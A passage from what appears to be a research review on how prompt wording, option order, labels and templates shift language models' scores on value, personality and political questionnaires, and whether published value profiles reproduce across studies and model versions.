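Kang used a regularity in human answers to test how models react to the order of questions. Take two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and let $p_{AB}$ stand for the probabilities of the answers when A comes first and $p_{BA}$ for those when B comes first. The test statistic is

$$q = [p_{AB}(\text{yes}, \text{no}) + p_{AB}(\text{no}, \text{yes})] - [p_{BA}(\text{yes}, \text{no}) + p_{BA}(\text{no}, \text{yes})]$$

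Each bracket is the probability, for one question order, that a respondent answers the two questions differently. The QQ (quantum question) equality states that $q = 0$, so the order may change how many people say "yes" to each question but not how many answer the two questions differently. The equality comes from a theory that describes judgement with the mathematics of quantum measurement. In the poll on Clinton and Gore, the two probabilities were 0.221 and 0.225. The equality held approximately in 72 sets of human data.

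A simple habit of repetition also satisfies it. Suppose a share $r$ of respondents repeat their first answer and the rest answer the second question as if it had come first. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares who say "yes" to A and B when each comes first, the probability of two different answers is

$$(1 - r)\,[a(1 - b) + (1 - a)b]$$

in either order. With $r = 0.4$, this predicts 57% for Clinton and 61% for Gore in second place, very close to the poll. But it also predicts that 30% of people would give different answers, compared with about 22% in reality, and the repetition account fails across the other human data too. A model that passes the test may therefore only be copying its earlier answers.

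Kang tested Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from older surveys, three reused survey questions with different names, and five were new. To get the probability of every pair of answers without sampling, Kang read the first-token probabilities for the first question, put each possible answer into the chat history in turn, and then read the probabilities for the second question. Thirteen of the 18 pairs violated the equality by more than the tolerance of 0.02.

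Kang warns against reading this as a difference from people, because the model's answers were too close to certain. On 17 of the 18 pairs, it gave one answer a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the measured positions. If every answer is certain, the two answers either always differ or never differ in a given order, so $q$ can only be −1, 0 or 1. A model that says "no" to everything passes perfectly, and a single answer that flips with the order produces the largest possible violation. When the model was told to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll, its answers remained nearly certain on 7 of the 8 pairs tested.

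The labels also affected the result. Kang swapped which answer belonged to which letter on the 13 pairs that used the labels A and B, and the verdict changed on four. For one pair from a 1997 survey, $q$ was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other. The average, +0.18, is far from both. The study tested one small model, so it can't show how language models in general react to question order. But it does show that researchers should check how certain a model is before they treat its probabilities as a distribution of survey answers.

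### Does it help that people are sensitive too?

Tjuatja and colleagues note that sensitivity to a prompt may not be "a wholly negative thing", since people react to instructions as well. Krosnick (1999) reports that evidence from many directions now challenges a stronger, older view among survey researchers, that different wordings give different results but are all equally informative about what people think. If that view were right, a value profile that changed with the prompt would need no correction. It is still plausible that a model's scores can be useful despite some sensitivity, as people's are.

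Krosnick and Alwin's experiment supports this weaker claim. Reversing the order on the card moved good manners from fifth place to eleventh and consideration from sixth to third, so people's rankings of values can change a great deal too. Honesty stayed first, and acting like a proper boy or girl stayed last. GPT-4o mini's ranking also had a stable top and bottom, with large changes in between, across the five presentations of the PVQ-RR. Krosnick and Alwin found that the order had essentially no effect on the broad value dimension behind people's choices. A corresponding test for models would check whether Schwartz's values keep their circular arrangement even when a change of prompt shifts the scores.

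Models' answers don't always shift more than people's. The largest human shift was 17 points in that experiment and 8 in the Gallup poll. Several shifts in the Tjuatja and Braun tables are far larger, but others are smaller, and the yes-no bias Huang measured was close to zero for GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models. Results from old and small models make the reply that people are also sensitive to question design look weaker than it would for the best current models.

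Survey researchers can design around people's biases because they know that people tend to agree and that readers tend to favour early options. A bigger difficulty with models is that the direction of their bias varies with the model and the language, and sometimes with the labels. There are partial exceptions, such as the pull towards the last option that Rupprecht and colleagues found in almost all of their 18 models. Even so, a correction that works for one model may make another model's scores worse.

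Models also react to changes that should carry no information for a human reader, such as swapping the letters A and B while the answers stay the same. None of the explanations for question-design effects in people predicts a large shift from such a swap. Testing models only for effects known in people would therefore miss part of what makes a model's score unstable. People, on the other hand, get tired and forget the start of a list that someone reads aloud, and neither problem has a close counterpart in a short prompt.

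Percentages also describe different things for people and for models. When the share of people choosing good manners fell from 26.4% to 10.1%, at least 16 in every 100 would have answered differently with the other card, apart from chance. The remaining 84 may have had firm views that the order did not affect. When a model's share for an answer falls by 16 points over 50 runs, the probabilities of a single respondent have changed.

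A single model's scores should therefore be compared with those of one person who answers both versions. Split-ballot experiments don't allow this comparison because each person sees only one version. The few studies that make it are more favourable to models. Moore and colleagues found large models at least as consistent as individual people across paraphrases of controversial questions, though their measure favoured the models. In Du and colleagues' study, the three students who completed both wordings of the PVQ-40 chose the same option 95% of the time, whereas three of the four small models often changed their answers even when the wording stayed the same. These comparisons concern paraphrases, and individual people's reactions to relabelled or reversed options could be quite different.

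## Which changes move the scores most?

Most effects described so far come from studies that changed one part of a prompt, each with its own models, questions and measure of difference. A shift of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 can't be ranked against a correlation of 0.74. Ranking the changes requires experiments that test several of them on the same questionnaire and models, using the same measure.

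### Why not rank by statistical significance?

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one as large. When researchers run each of two prompts $n$ times, the usual test statistic for the difference between the two averages is

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/n}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations over the runs. A larger $n$ makes $t$ larger even if the shift stays the same. Hyland and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini 300 times per configuration on the PVQ-RR and required a $t$ beyond about ±3.12, a strict threshold because they tested 19 values at once. Their scores had an average standard deviation of 0.53 points, so a shift of about 0.14 points was enough. With 3,000 runs 0.04 points would have been enough, and with 30,000 runs 0.01.

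Tiny shifts can also be statistically significant when a model's answers vary little between runs. In the same experiments, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the score for universalism-concern by only a few hundredths of a point, but the drop was significant ($t$ = −4.03) because the score had been at the top of the scale in nearly every run, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Masculine wording raised humility by about 0.14 points, several times as much, but this change was not significant ($t$ = 2.58) because humility varied more between runs.

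Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass test to eight open models, each under 300 prompt configurations. In the four largest models, every factor they varied had a statistically significant effect on both axes, with one exception at p = 0.054. They call significance "near-automatic" at this sample size, so they rank the factors by how far each one moves the score.

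### A yardstick for the size of a shift

A shift in points is easier to judge next to the differences that a study wants to detect. The simplest comparison is

$$\text{relative shift} = \frac{|\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A|}{s_{\text{between}}}$$

where $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ are one model's average scores with two prompt templates, and $s_{\text{between}}$ is the standard deviation of the scores of different models. If the relative shift is 1, changing the template moves a model as far as models typically differ from the average model. A study that asks which country a model resembles needs the spread between countries instead, as in Khan and colleagues' benchmark of 0.114.

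Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, applied a version of this yardstick to twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen2.5 7B. The models answered ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, on subjects such as trust, God and abortion. The researchers wrote 30 system prompts, combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of describing the respondent, such as "average" or "typical". They also repeated one prompt ten times with different random seeds. For each model and question, they calculated

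$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The noise-to-signal ratio is the standard deviation over the repeated runs plus the standard deviation over the 30 prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs and 0.6 between prompts, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 0.9.

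The median ratio was 0.87 and the largest was 5.56. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question combinations with usable answers. On a map that places countries by their answers to these ten questions, a change of tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, which is comparable to the distances between countries. It moved Qwen2.5 3B by no more than 0.11 units.

These ratios may be somewhat too high. Adding the two standard deviations assumes the worst case, and treating them as independent sources of noise would give 0.67 instead of 0.9 in the example. Models accessed through a company's API, such as GPT-4o, also ran at their default temperature in the prompt experiment, so some of their sampling noise may count twice. But GPT-4o mini ran under the same conditions and had a median of 0.00, compared with 1.14 for GPT-4o, so the method alone does not explain GPT-4o's high ratio.

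The ratio also describes a single prompt, and an average over all 30 would be much steadier.

A ratio can be high because a model's scores are unstable or because the models hardly differ on that question. Either way, claims about differences between models are unreliable, but only the instability is a flaw in the model.

### Model, temperature and pronouns on the PVQ-RR

The Lancaster experiments are the best source for ranking these changes on a value questionnaire, because they tested several of them on the same 57 items. The baseline was always GPT-4o mini at temperature 1, with gender-neutral wording and all items in one prompt. Besides the five ways of presenting the items, Hyland and colleagues tried three other temperatures, feminine and masculine wording, and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

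For changes of model, temperature and wording, the reported results are $t$-values and the number of values with a significant difference. The table gives the average size of the shift over the 19 values, in points. For these three changes, the shifts are calculated by multiplying each $t$ by its standard error. For changes of presentation, they come directly from the average scores. The conversion from $t$-values is approximate because it assumes that scores vary as much between runs after the change as before. Chance alone would produce an average shift of about 0.03.

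| Change from the baseline | Average shift in points | Values with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt for each item | 0.57 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 | 14 of 19 |
| One prompt, items shuffled | 0.39 | not reported |
| One chat, printed order | 0.38 | not reported |
| One chat, items shuffled | 0.32 | not reported |
| Feminine wording | 0.14 | 8 of 19 |
| Masculine wording | 0.13 | 5 of 19 |
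| Temperature 0.5 | 0.12 | 8 of 19 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.06 | 3 of 19 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.06 | 2 of 19 |

In Hyland and colleagues' study, asking the items separately moved the scores further than changing the model did, and shuffling the items moved them about as far. The paper concludes that the choice of model had the largest effect, but this is true only of the changes tested for significance. If one team shuffles the items and another doesn't, their profiles of the same model could differ about as much as those of GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gendered wording and a temperature of 0.5 moved the scores about a third as far as changing the model did.

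The counts in the last column can be misleading, because feminine and masculine wording shifted the scores by nearly the same amount but have counts of 8 and 5, respectively. The masculine shift was concentrated in fewer values, especially power-dominance, which fell by roughly 0.6 points from a baseline of 1.06. Feminine wording lowered power-dominance by about 0.5 points and raised the score for face by about 0.36 points, while masculine wording hardly changed face.

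Hyland and colleagues suggest that the differences may arise because the model associates different answers with men and women, because it identifies more with one gender, or by chance alone. Chance is very unlikely to explain the larger shifts, one of which had a $t$ of −11.54 in 300 runs.

These are all raw scores, and some shifts partly reflect a general rise or fall that centring would remove. The comparison also covers only two models, both from OpenAI and one much older than the other. If the models had been more alike, the prompt changes would look larger relative to the difference between them.

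These changes did not include the questionnaire's language, which *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested on another version of the instrument. Ten models answered the PVQ-40 in English and Chinese, and each model's two profiles correlated at 0.954 or more, a much closer match than the moral-foundation and political results in several languages would suggest. If a model's value scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, a correlation of 0.954 means individual scores can still stray by about 0.3 points from those predicted from the other language. The researchers also had five models rewrite the prompt. The rewrites changed questionnaire scores moderately but barely changed choices in everyday scenarios.

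### Ten changes to the World Values Survey

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, made more kinds of change. They gave 62 WVS questions to nine models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the original form and with ten changes. Five of these affected the answer options or the end of the prompt:

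- reversing the order of the options
- removing "don't know"
- adding or removing a middle option (two conditions)
- adding a sentence that the answer "is very important to my research"
- reversing the options and paraphrasing the question at the same time

The other five changed only the question. Three introduced different kinds of typing error, one replaced five words with synonyms, and one paraphrased the whole question. With 12 conditions and 25 repetitions, the total is 167,400 simulated interviews.

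The researchers counted how many questions kept exactly the same answer distribution after a change. For Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro this was often more than half of the questions, and for Llama 3.2 1B it was under 5% on average. Combining a paraphrase with reversed options left the fewest answer distributions unchanged in every model except Phi-3.5 mini. Reversing the options, or adding or removing the middle one, altered the answers to more questions than removing "don't know" or adding an emotional sentence. Among the changes to the question, paraphrasing altered more answers than substituting synonyms in most models, and swapping two letters altered fewer than typing a wrong one. Answers on ten-point scales changed more often than answers on four-point scales.

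The measure is strict. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and a neighbouring answer 5% of the time, two sets of 25 answers to the identical prompt would match exactly only about 27% of the time. Part of the gap between large and small models therefore reflects random variation in their answers, which Rupprecht and colleagues found to be greater in small models. The ranking of changes within one model is more reliable, because the same random variation affects each change.

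The measure also does not count how far an answer moves. On a ten-point scale, a move from 7 to 8 counts the same as a move from 1 to 10. These results therefore show how often a change in wording or format alters the answers, but not whether it moves a model further than the distance between two countries.

The poor result for the combined change does not mean that paraphrasing and reversal strengthen each other. If each change alone leaves the answers to 60% of questions unchanged, and their effects are independent, the two together would leave 36% unchanged. Only a figure below that would be evidence that they strengthen each other. The two reversals also differed slightly. According to the appendix, the combined version kept each number with its label, so the list began with "4-Not important at all", while the simple reversal renumbered the labels.

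All nine models favoured the last option. (The 18 models mentioned earlier come from a later version of the study.) Llama 3.1 8B chose the option originally listed first more than 20 times as often when it was moved to the end. This preference for the last option is the study's clearest result because it shows which way answers shift, not only that they shift.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) suggests that such changes have milder effects. It varied several parts of a prompt that asked models which values apply in a scenario, and counted how often the answers matched the most common one. Across prompts, the answers were mostly the same on whether a value was encouraged, discouraged or neutral, but differed on how strongly. The way the prompt defined each value mattered more than the framing around it, as one might expect, since a new definition can change the question.

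### Instructions and symbols against personas

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, asked how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the prompt's form and how much from what the researcher wants to measure. They gave 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters two personality tests that Tosato and colleagues had also used, the Big Five Inventory and a short test of traits such as manipulativeness. Each model answered as five different people. For each person, the researchers used five wordings of the description, five instructions, five wordings of the item and five sets of option symbols, such as 1–5, A–E or x1–x5. All combinations, across the five people, give 3,125 prompts per item.

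To compare two prompts, they read the probabilities of the five answer options and calculated the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. For answers on an ordered scale, this is

$$W_1(P, Q) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} |F_P(j) - F_Q(j)|$$

where $F_P(j)$ is the probability that prompt $P$ gives an answer of $j$ or lower. If one prompt always gives 4 and another gives 4 and 5 equally often, the distance is 0.5. If the second always gives 1, it is 3. Unlike the count of exact matches in the WVS experiment, this measure separates a small move from a large one.

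On the Big Five Inventory, answers to two prompts for the same item and person differed on average by between 0.50 points (Ministral 3 3B) and 1.05 points (Qwen3 0.6B). In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the item or the person's description. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the symbols.

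Schwager and colleagues then split up the variation. For each part of the prompt, they calculated the share of the total squared distance that disappears when they compare only prompts in which that part is the same:

$$R^2_k = \frac{SS_T - SS_W(k)}{SS_T}$$

Here $SS_T$ is the sum of squared distances over all pairs of prompts, divided by the number of prompts, and $SS_W(k)$ is the corresponding sum within groups of prompts that share the same variant of part $k$. The artefact share is the sum of the $R^2$ values of the four parts that should not matter, divided by that sum plus the $R^2$ of the person. For example, if the person explains 20% of the variation, while the instruction explains 15%, the symbols 10%, the item wording 3% and the description's wording 2%, the artefact share is 30/50, or 60%.

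For most models and items, differences between equivalent prompts explained more than 50% of the variation, more than the identity of the person did. This share was lower in models with 14 billion parameters, but still above 50% on some items. On the second test, the share for the typical item was 80% to 100% in most models.

The artefact share depends heavily on the choice of people. One of them is a 28-year-old who likes street photography and yoga, puts off her financial paperwork and writes code late at night. These details are weak evidence of whether she is manipulative, so a careful model has little reason to answer differently for her than for someone else. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that people with sharply different traits would have raised the $R^2$ of the person and lowered the artefact share.

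The instructions were not fully equivalent either. One tells the model that it is taking part in a "psychological evaluation", which Salecha and colleagues found can make answers more flattering. Only one tells it to answer "in a way that matches your description". The large effect of the instruction may therefore be partly an appropriate response to a different request. That explanation does not apply to the option symbols, since "a" and "A" mean the same thing on a rating scale.

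The result comes from personality tests on small models with reasoning switched off, and is based on probabilities at the point where the answer begins. The study also did not vary the order of the options, which had a strong effect in the WVS experiment.

### Why did 2,500 settings look reliable?

An earlier experiment with a similar design came to the opposite conclusion, that the models' scores are reliable. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) combined five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders, for 2,500 settings. In every setting, they gave the Big Five Inventory to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, with 17 to 27 items per prompt. They base their main analysis on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

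For each option of each factor, such as German or capital letters, one study compared the average trait score in settings that used it with the average in settings that didn't. The two averages differed by more than 0.15 points on the five-point scale in only 7 of the 135 comparisons. The standard deviation of the trait scores across the 2,500 settings was 0.3 or 0.4, while among people it is 0.7 to 0.9.

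Averages over hundreds of settings can hide large effects that occur only in some combinations. Huang, Jiao and colleagues found 77 settings that produced very different personality scores, nearly all with Arabic numerals, a descending scale, and Arabic or Chinese text. Even if all 77 had shifted a trait's score by 2 points, the average for the 1,250 descending settings would have moved by only 0.12, too little to count as a difference. A researcher who used one of those settings would have published a quite different profile.

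The comparison with people also sets a lenient standard. It shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores vary less with the prompt than people's scores vary from person to person, which matters if the model is meant to represent one person among many. But it doesn't show that the scores can distinguish two models. If the prompt alone gives each model's score a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two identical models tested with different templates would have a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42.

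The numbers are closer to those of Schwager and colleagues than the conclusions are. If the 2,500 scores for a trait are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, two randomly chosen scores differ by about 0.34 points on average. The corresponding distance in *The Unsampled Truth* is at least 0.5 points, but that is for single items. A trait score averages eight to ten items, so shifts in opposite directions cancel, and the inventory's reverse-keyed items also cancel some of the response bias.

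Model size may account for some of the remaining gap. Schwager and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. Huang, Jiao and colleagues name GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro as stable in their conclusion but leave out Llama 3.1 8B, the only small model they tested.

They also discuss a study by Akshat Gupta and colleagues, which found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores changed between three instructions that are among the 2,500 settings. They attribute the disagreement to scoring, because Gupta and colleagues used the most likely of several answers instead of the average. As with majority answers and means on the MFQ, the same replies can look stable or unstable depending on how a researcher combines them.

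### Three hundred configurations of a political test

In the Political Compass study, Debevc and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion. They varied the language (14 options), the introduction, the instruction, whether the question or the options came first, the kind of label, the order of labels and options, and the length and wording of a persona. With a persona, these choices allow 134,400 combinations. They drew 300 of them by Latin hypercube sampling, which uses each option of a factor about equally often, so each language came up about 21 times.

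They then estimated how much each factor contributes to the variation in the final score, as a standard deviation in compass points. They compared these estimates with the differences between the political personas' average scores, which the test should detect.

Debevc and colleagues report that changing the instruction, the language or the answer format had a considerable influence on scores. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, had the least influence. With 300 draws, the method can estimate each factor's separate effect but not the effect of every combination, and the outliers in the 2,500-settings study show that combinations can matter.

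In the worst case, option order would determine every answer. A model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about 0 on the study's economic axis and +4.36 on its social axis, which is clearly authoritarian. The researchers averaged over four arrangements of labels and options to remove the effect of order.

### Which results are comparable?

| Change | Instrument | Models | Measure | Size | Study |
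|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts instead of one | PVQ-RR | GPT-4o mini | Average shift per value | 0.57 points | Hyland and colleagues |
| Gendered instead of neutral wording | PVQ-RR | GPT-4o mini | Average shift per value | 0.13 to 0.14 points | Hyland and colleagues |
| Temperature 0.5 instead of 1 | PVQ-RR | GPT-4o mini | Average shift per value | 0.12 points | Hyland and colleagues |
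| English to Chinese | PVQ-40 | 10 models | Correlation of profiles | 0.954 to 0.991 | *Knowing But Not Doing* |
| Tone and respondent description, plus random seeds | 10 value-survey questions | 12 models | Noise-to-signal ratio | Median 0.87, above 1 in 42% of cases | Nguyen and Ahmad |
| Paraphrase with reversed options | 62 WVS questions | 9 models | Share of questions with identical answers | Lowest of all changes in 8 models | Rupprecht and colleagues |
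| Reversed options, or middle option added or removed | 62 WVS questions | 9 models | Share of questions with identical answers | Lower than without "don't know" or with an emotional plea | Rupprecht and colleagues |
| Instruction, symbols, item wording and persona wording | Big Five Inventory | 13 open models | Average distance between prompts, per item | 0.50 to 1.05 points | Schwager and colleagues |
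| Instruction, item wording, language, labels and order | Big Five Inventory | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Standard deviation of trait scores | 0.3 to 0.4 points | Huang, Jiao and colleagues |
| Instruction, language and answer format | Political Compass | 8 open models | Standard deviation in compass points | Quantisation smaller than all of these | Debevc and colleagues |

The three PVQ-RR rows are directly comparable, and so are the two rows on the 62 WVS questions. Across studies, only the order of the changes within each study can be compared, and even that comparison is uncertain. The two Big Five rows share a questionnaire and a five-point scale, but one describes single items and the other whole traits. Although Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio has no unit, it isn't directly comparable to the Lancaster result that separate prompts moved the scores 1.4 times as far as a change of model, because its denominator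 is a standard deviation over twelve models and the Lancaster comparison uses the difference between two.

With those limits, the studies agree that the text around the items deserves as much attention as the items. Presentation, instructions and answer format were among the largest influences wherever researchers compared them with smaller edits, while temperature, pronouns and quantisation were among the smallest. Paraphrasing disrupted scores more than typing errors or synonyms did in most models on the WVS, but less than new instructions or symbols did on the personality tests. Reasoning can't be ranked yet, because none of these experiments compared it with the other changes on a value questionnaire using the same measure.

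## Do published value profiles reproduce across studies and model versions?

A published value profile records how one model answered one prompt template at one time. Another team can check it by running the same prompt on the same model, writing a new template, or testing a later version of the model. Agreement between repeated runs shows only that the first team collected enough answers. Agreement between templates is better evidence that the scores reflect the model rather than the wording. Agreement between versions suggests a cause that isn't specific to one model, such as a company's training methods or a questionnaire that draws similar answers from almost any respondent.

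### Why can exact repetition be impossible?

Some published value profiles can't be retested because companies have withdrawn the models. Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave GPT-3 a questionnaire on Schwartz's values, but OpenAI has since switched off the original GPT-3 models. Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, tested Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023, and Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini. Open models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

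A product can also change while its name stays the same. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues used the commercial chat versions with their default settings, so the companies chose the temperature and any hidden system prompt and could change both later.

Even an unchanged model may return different text for the same prompt. *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because the server processes requests in groups, and the grouping slightly affects the calculation. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 texts were identical.

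Published descriptions also omit details needed to repeat a test. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, prints the instruction but does not state how many times each model answered the questionnaire. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, told models to pretend to be human, and added "Please, pretend just for the sake of the game" when that was not enough. A team repeating the test would need to know which models received the extra sentence.

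Small samples also make value profiles harder to reproduce. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues ran each model ten times. If their scores varied between runs as much as GPT-4o mini's did in the Lancaster experiments (a standard deviation of about 0.53 points), an average over ten runs would have a standard error of 0.53/√10, or 0.17. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of 0.24. People's five most important values lie within 0.29 points of one another, so two exact repetitions of the study could easily rank values that close together differently.

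Finally, earlier answers in a chat can influence later ones, so Hadar-Shoval and colleagues opened a separate tab for every run. That may no longer keep runs independent, since some chat products now carry information from one conversation into the next.

### How far do the Schwartz profiles agree?

The table compares five studies. Rozen et al., Hyland et al., and Hadar-Shoval et al. used the PVQ-RR, and Segerer used the PVQ-40.

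| Study | Models | Prompt and runs | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotto and colleagues | GPT-3 | With and without a memory of its earlier answers | Similar to people, with the memory | Similar to people, with the memory |
| Hadar-Shoval and colleagues | Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Rate the personality the creators wanted; 10 runs | Universalism and self-direction, compared with people | Achievement, power and security, compared with people |
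| Rozen and colleagues | GPT-4, Gemini Pro, four open models | Five prompts; 300 runs each | Benevolence (GPT-4 with a value anchor) | Power-dominance (GPT-4 with a value anchor) |
| Hyland and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Much the same request as Hadar-Shoval and colleagues; 300 runs | Universalism-concern and universalism-tolerance | Both power values |
| Segerer | Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 | Rate how much the person is like you; runs not stated | Benevolence and universalism together | Power and achievement together, clearly only in DeepSeek R1 |

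In most rows, concern for others scores high and power scores low, although the teams used different models and questions. The rest of the profile is less settled. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues found that all four of their models scored higher on self-direction than people do. Hyland and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's score for self-direction-thought depended heavily on how they presented the items.

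GPT-3 is the clearest case of a conclusion that changed with the prompt template. Miotto and colleagues found that its values resembled people's only when the prompt reminded it of its previous responses. A model that sees its earlier responses can adjust later ratings to fit them, so the reminder may partly explain the resemblance.

Whether models score high on security depends on whether the comparison is with their other values or with people's scores. In their review, Ye and colleagues write that language models lean towards universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and they cite Hadar-Shoval and colleagues among their sources. But Hadar-Shoval and colleagues list security among the values that all four models rated lower than people did. These statements could both be true of one profile. If people's centred score for security is 0.4 and a model's is 0.2, security is above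 the model's own average but below the human level.

Segerer estimated how the value group and the model changed the odds of a higher rating. Items on benevolence and universalism had about 3.5 times the odds of items on openness to change. Power and achievement items had somewhat lower odds, but the difference was not significant for Gemini and ChatGPT. DeepSeek R1 rated them much lower, with odds about an eighth of what its other answers would predict. The 95% interval for that factor runs from 0.005 to 0.91, so the difference between models could be very large or almost nothing, which makes it hard to interpret.

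Segerer connects DeepSeek's low ratings with collectivist norms in Chinese text, but the explanations he quotes suggest another cause. DeepSeek's explanation for rejecting a portrait about impressing others was "As an AI, I don't have personal goals, ambitions". Gemini's explanation was that its developers do judge its performance, and it chose "a little like me". The two models may therefore have differed in whether they treated the question as applying to them. DeepSeek R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, which could make such objections more likely. ChatGPT gave the highest ratings in all four value groups, so its raw scores would suggest stronger values even if its priorities were the same as Gemini's.

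The instruction that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues used avoids the objection, because a model can describe what its creators wanted without claiming any ambitions of its own. They also tried a slightly reworded version and found the answers highly consistent, but this was a mild test because both versions asked about the creators' intentions. A statistical procedure could tell the four models apart by their scores. However, with only 40 completed questionnaires and up to 19 scores each, the procedure could partly have fitted chance differences, and it did not show whether the same differences would appear under another prompt.

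### Moral foundations and the World Values Survey

Studies that use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire are harder to compare because researchers summarised the answers in different ways. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models. They also summarised a 2024 study in which Nunes and colleagues compared the questionnaire with short scenarios about moral violations.

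| Study | Models | Instrument and runs | Main result on reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues (2023) | GPT-3, PaLM | MFQ-30; 50 runs, majority answer | Prompts could change which foundations a model stressed |
| Nunes and colleagues (2024) | Claude 2.1, GPT-4 | MFQ and scenarios | Low reliability, reasonable agreement with the scenarios |
| *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) | Four models, including GPT-4o mini | MFQ-2 in eight languages | Profiles differed between languages |
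| Costa and colleagues (2025) | 15 models | MFQ-30; ten runs for each of 100 personas | Steadiness depended mostly on the company |
| Jung and colleagues (2025) | 17 models | MFQ; five runs of each form | Stable under paraphrase, much less so when the options were reversed |

Researchers often describe chat models as giving the most weight to care and fairness. Lee and colleagues' results fit this description, because personas changed the answers least on those two foundations. This order does not hold for every model. Jung and colleagues cite work by Pellert and colleagues on older BERT-type models, whose answers stressed moral norms usually associated with conservative views. Among people, conservatives tend to give loyalty, authority and purity about as much weight as care and fairness.

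BERT and its relatives learned to fill in missing words and had no training as helpful assistants. The contrast suggests that the emphasis on care and fairness comes largely from assistant training. But some of the contrast may come from differences in how answers are given and scored, because models that fill in blanks need a different method for both.

The closest thing to a reproduced result on the World Values Survey comes from Haslett and colleagues, who tested ten Chinese and ten American models. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, on both the nineteen survey items and the MFQ-2. Asking in Chinese or assigning a Chinese persona reduced the difference only slightly. But all the answers came from one team's template. In Libovický's experiments, reasoning moved Mistral 7B closer to American answers with one decoding method and further away with another, so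 a second template might change the size of the difference or which models show it most.

### What does a recurring order show?

Two profiles can agree closely without having anything specific in common. People also tend to rank benevolence high and power last, and a model trained on what people write is likely to repeat that order. Suppose that every model's profile consists of a common profile, which varies across the values with variance $\sigma_h^2$, plus deviations of its own with variance $\sigma_d^2$. If the deviations of two models are unrelated, the correlation between their profiles is

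$$r = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_d^2}$$

With standard deviations of 0.9 for the common profile and 0.3 for the deviations, $r$ is 0.81/0.90, or 0.90. A new version of a model could thus correlate at 0.90 with the old one even if its deviations from the common profile were unrelated to the old model's.

To find out whether a model has kept its own profile, a researcher therefore has to subtract the common profile first. Huang and colleagues did this for moral judgements in six languages and could still match most models to their own profiles. None of the five studies of Schwartz's values did this for successive versions of a model.

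The common order might also result from socially desirable answering. Helping others sounds better than controlling them, and the portraits in the PVQ make it easy to recognise which value they describe. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues point out that the answer scale has two options for "not like me" and four for "like me" because people find most values desirable. Ye and colleagues call the typical result a "superficially coherent prosocial profile".

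A tendency to give answers that look good does not explain every result, though. Achievement is a respectable value, yet Hadar-Shoval and colleagues found that all four models scored lower on it than people did. By contrast, when Bodroža and colleagues had GPT-4o pretend to be human, it scored above average on conscientiousness and on a scale for exaggerated claims of competence and status. A model might be expected to play down ambition when describing what its creators wanted, but to claim success when playing a human. The two studies used different models and questionnaires, so their results can't be compared directly, but they suggest that models' answers depend on the role in the prompt as well as on what sounds admirable.

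Hadar-Shoval and colleagues argue that the profiles are more than socially desirable answers, because the models' value scores strongly predicted how they responded to mental-health dilemmas that set two values against each other. The scores do carry over to another kind of question, but a model that tends to sound tolerant could do so on both the questionnaire and the dilemmas. That tendency can also be a stable property of the model, so a profile can be both stable and a product of desirable answering.

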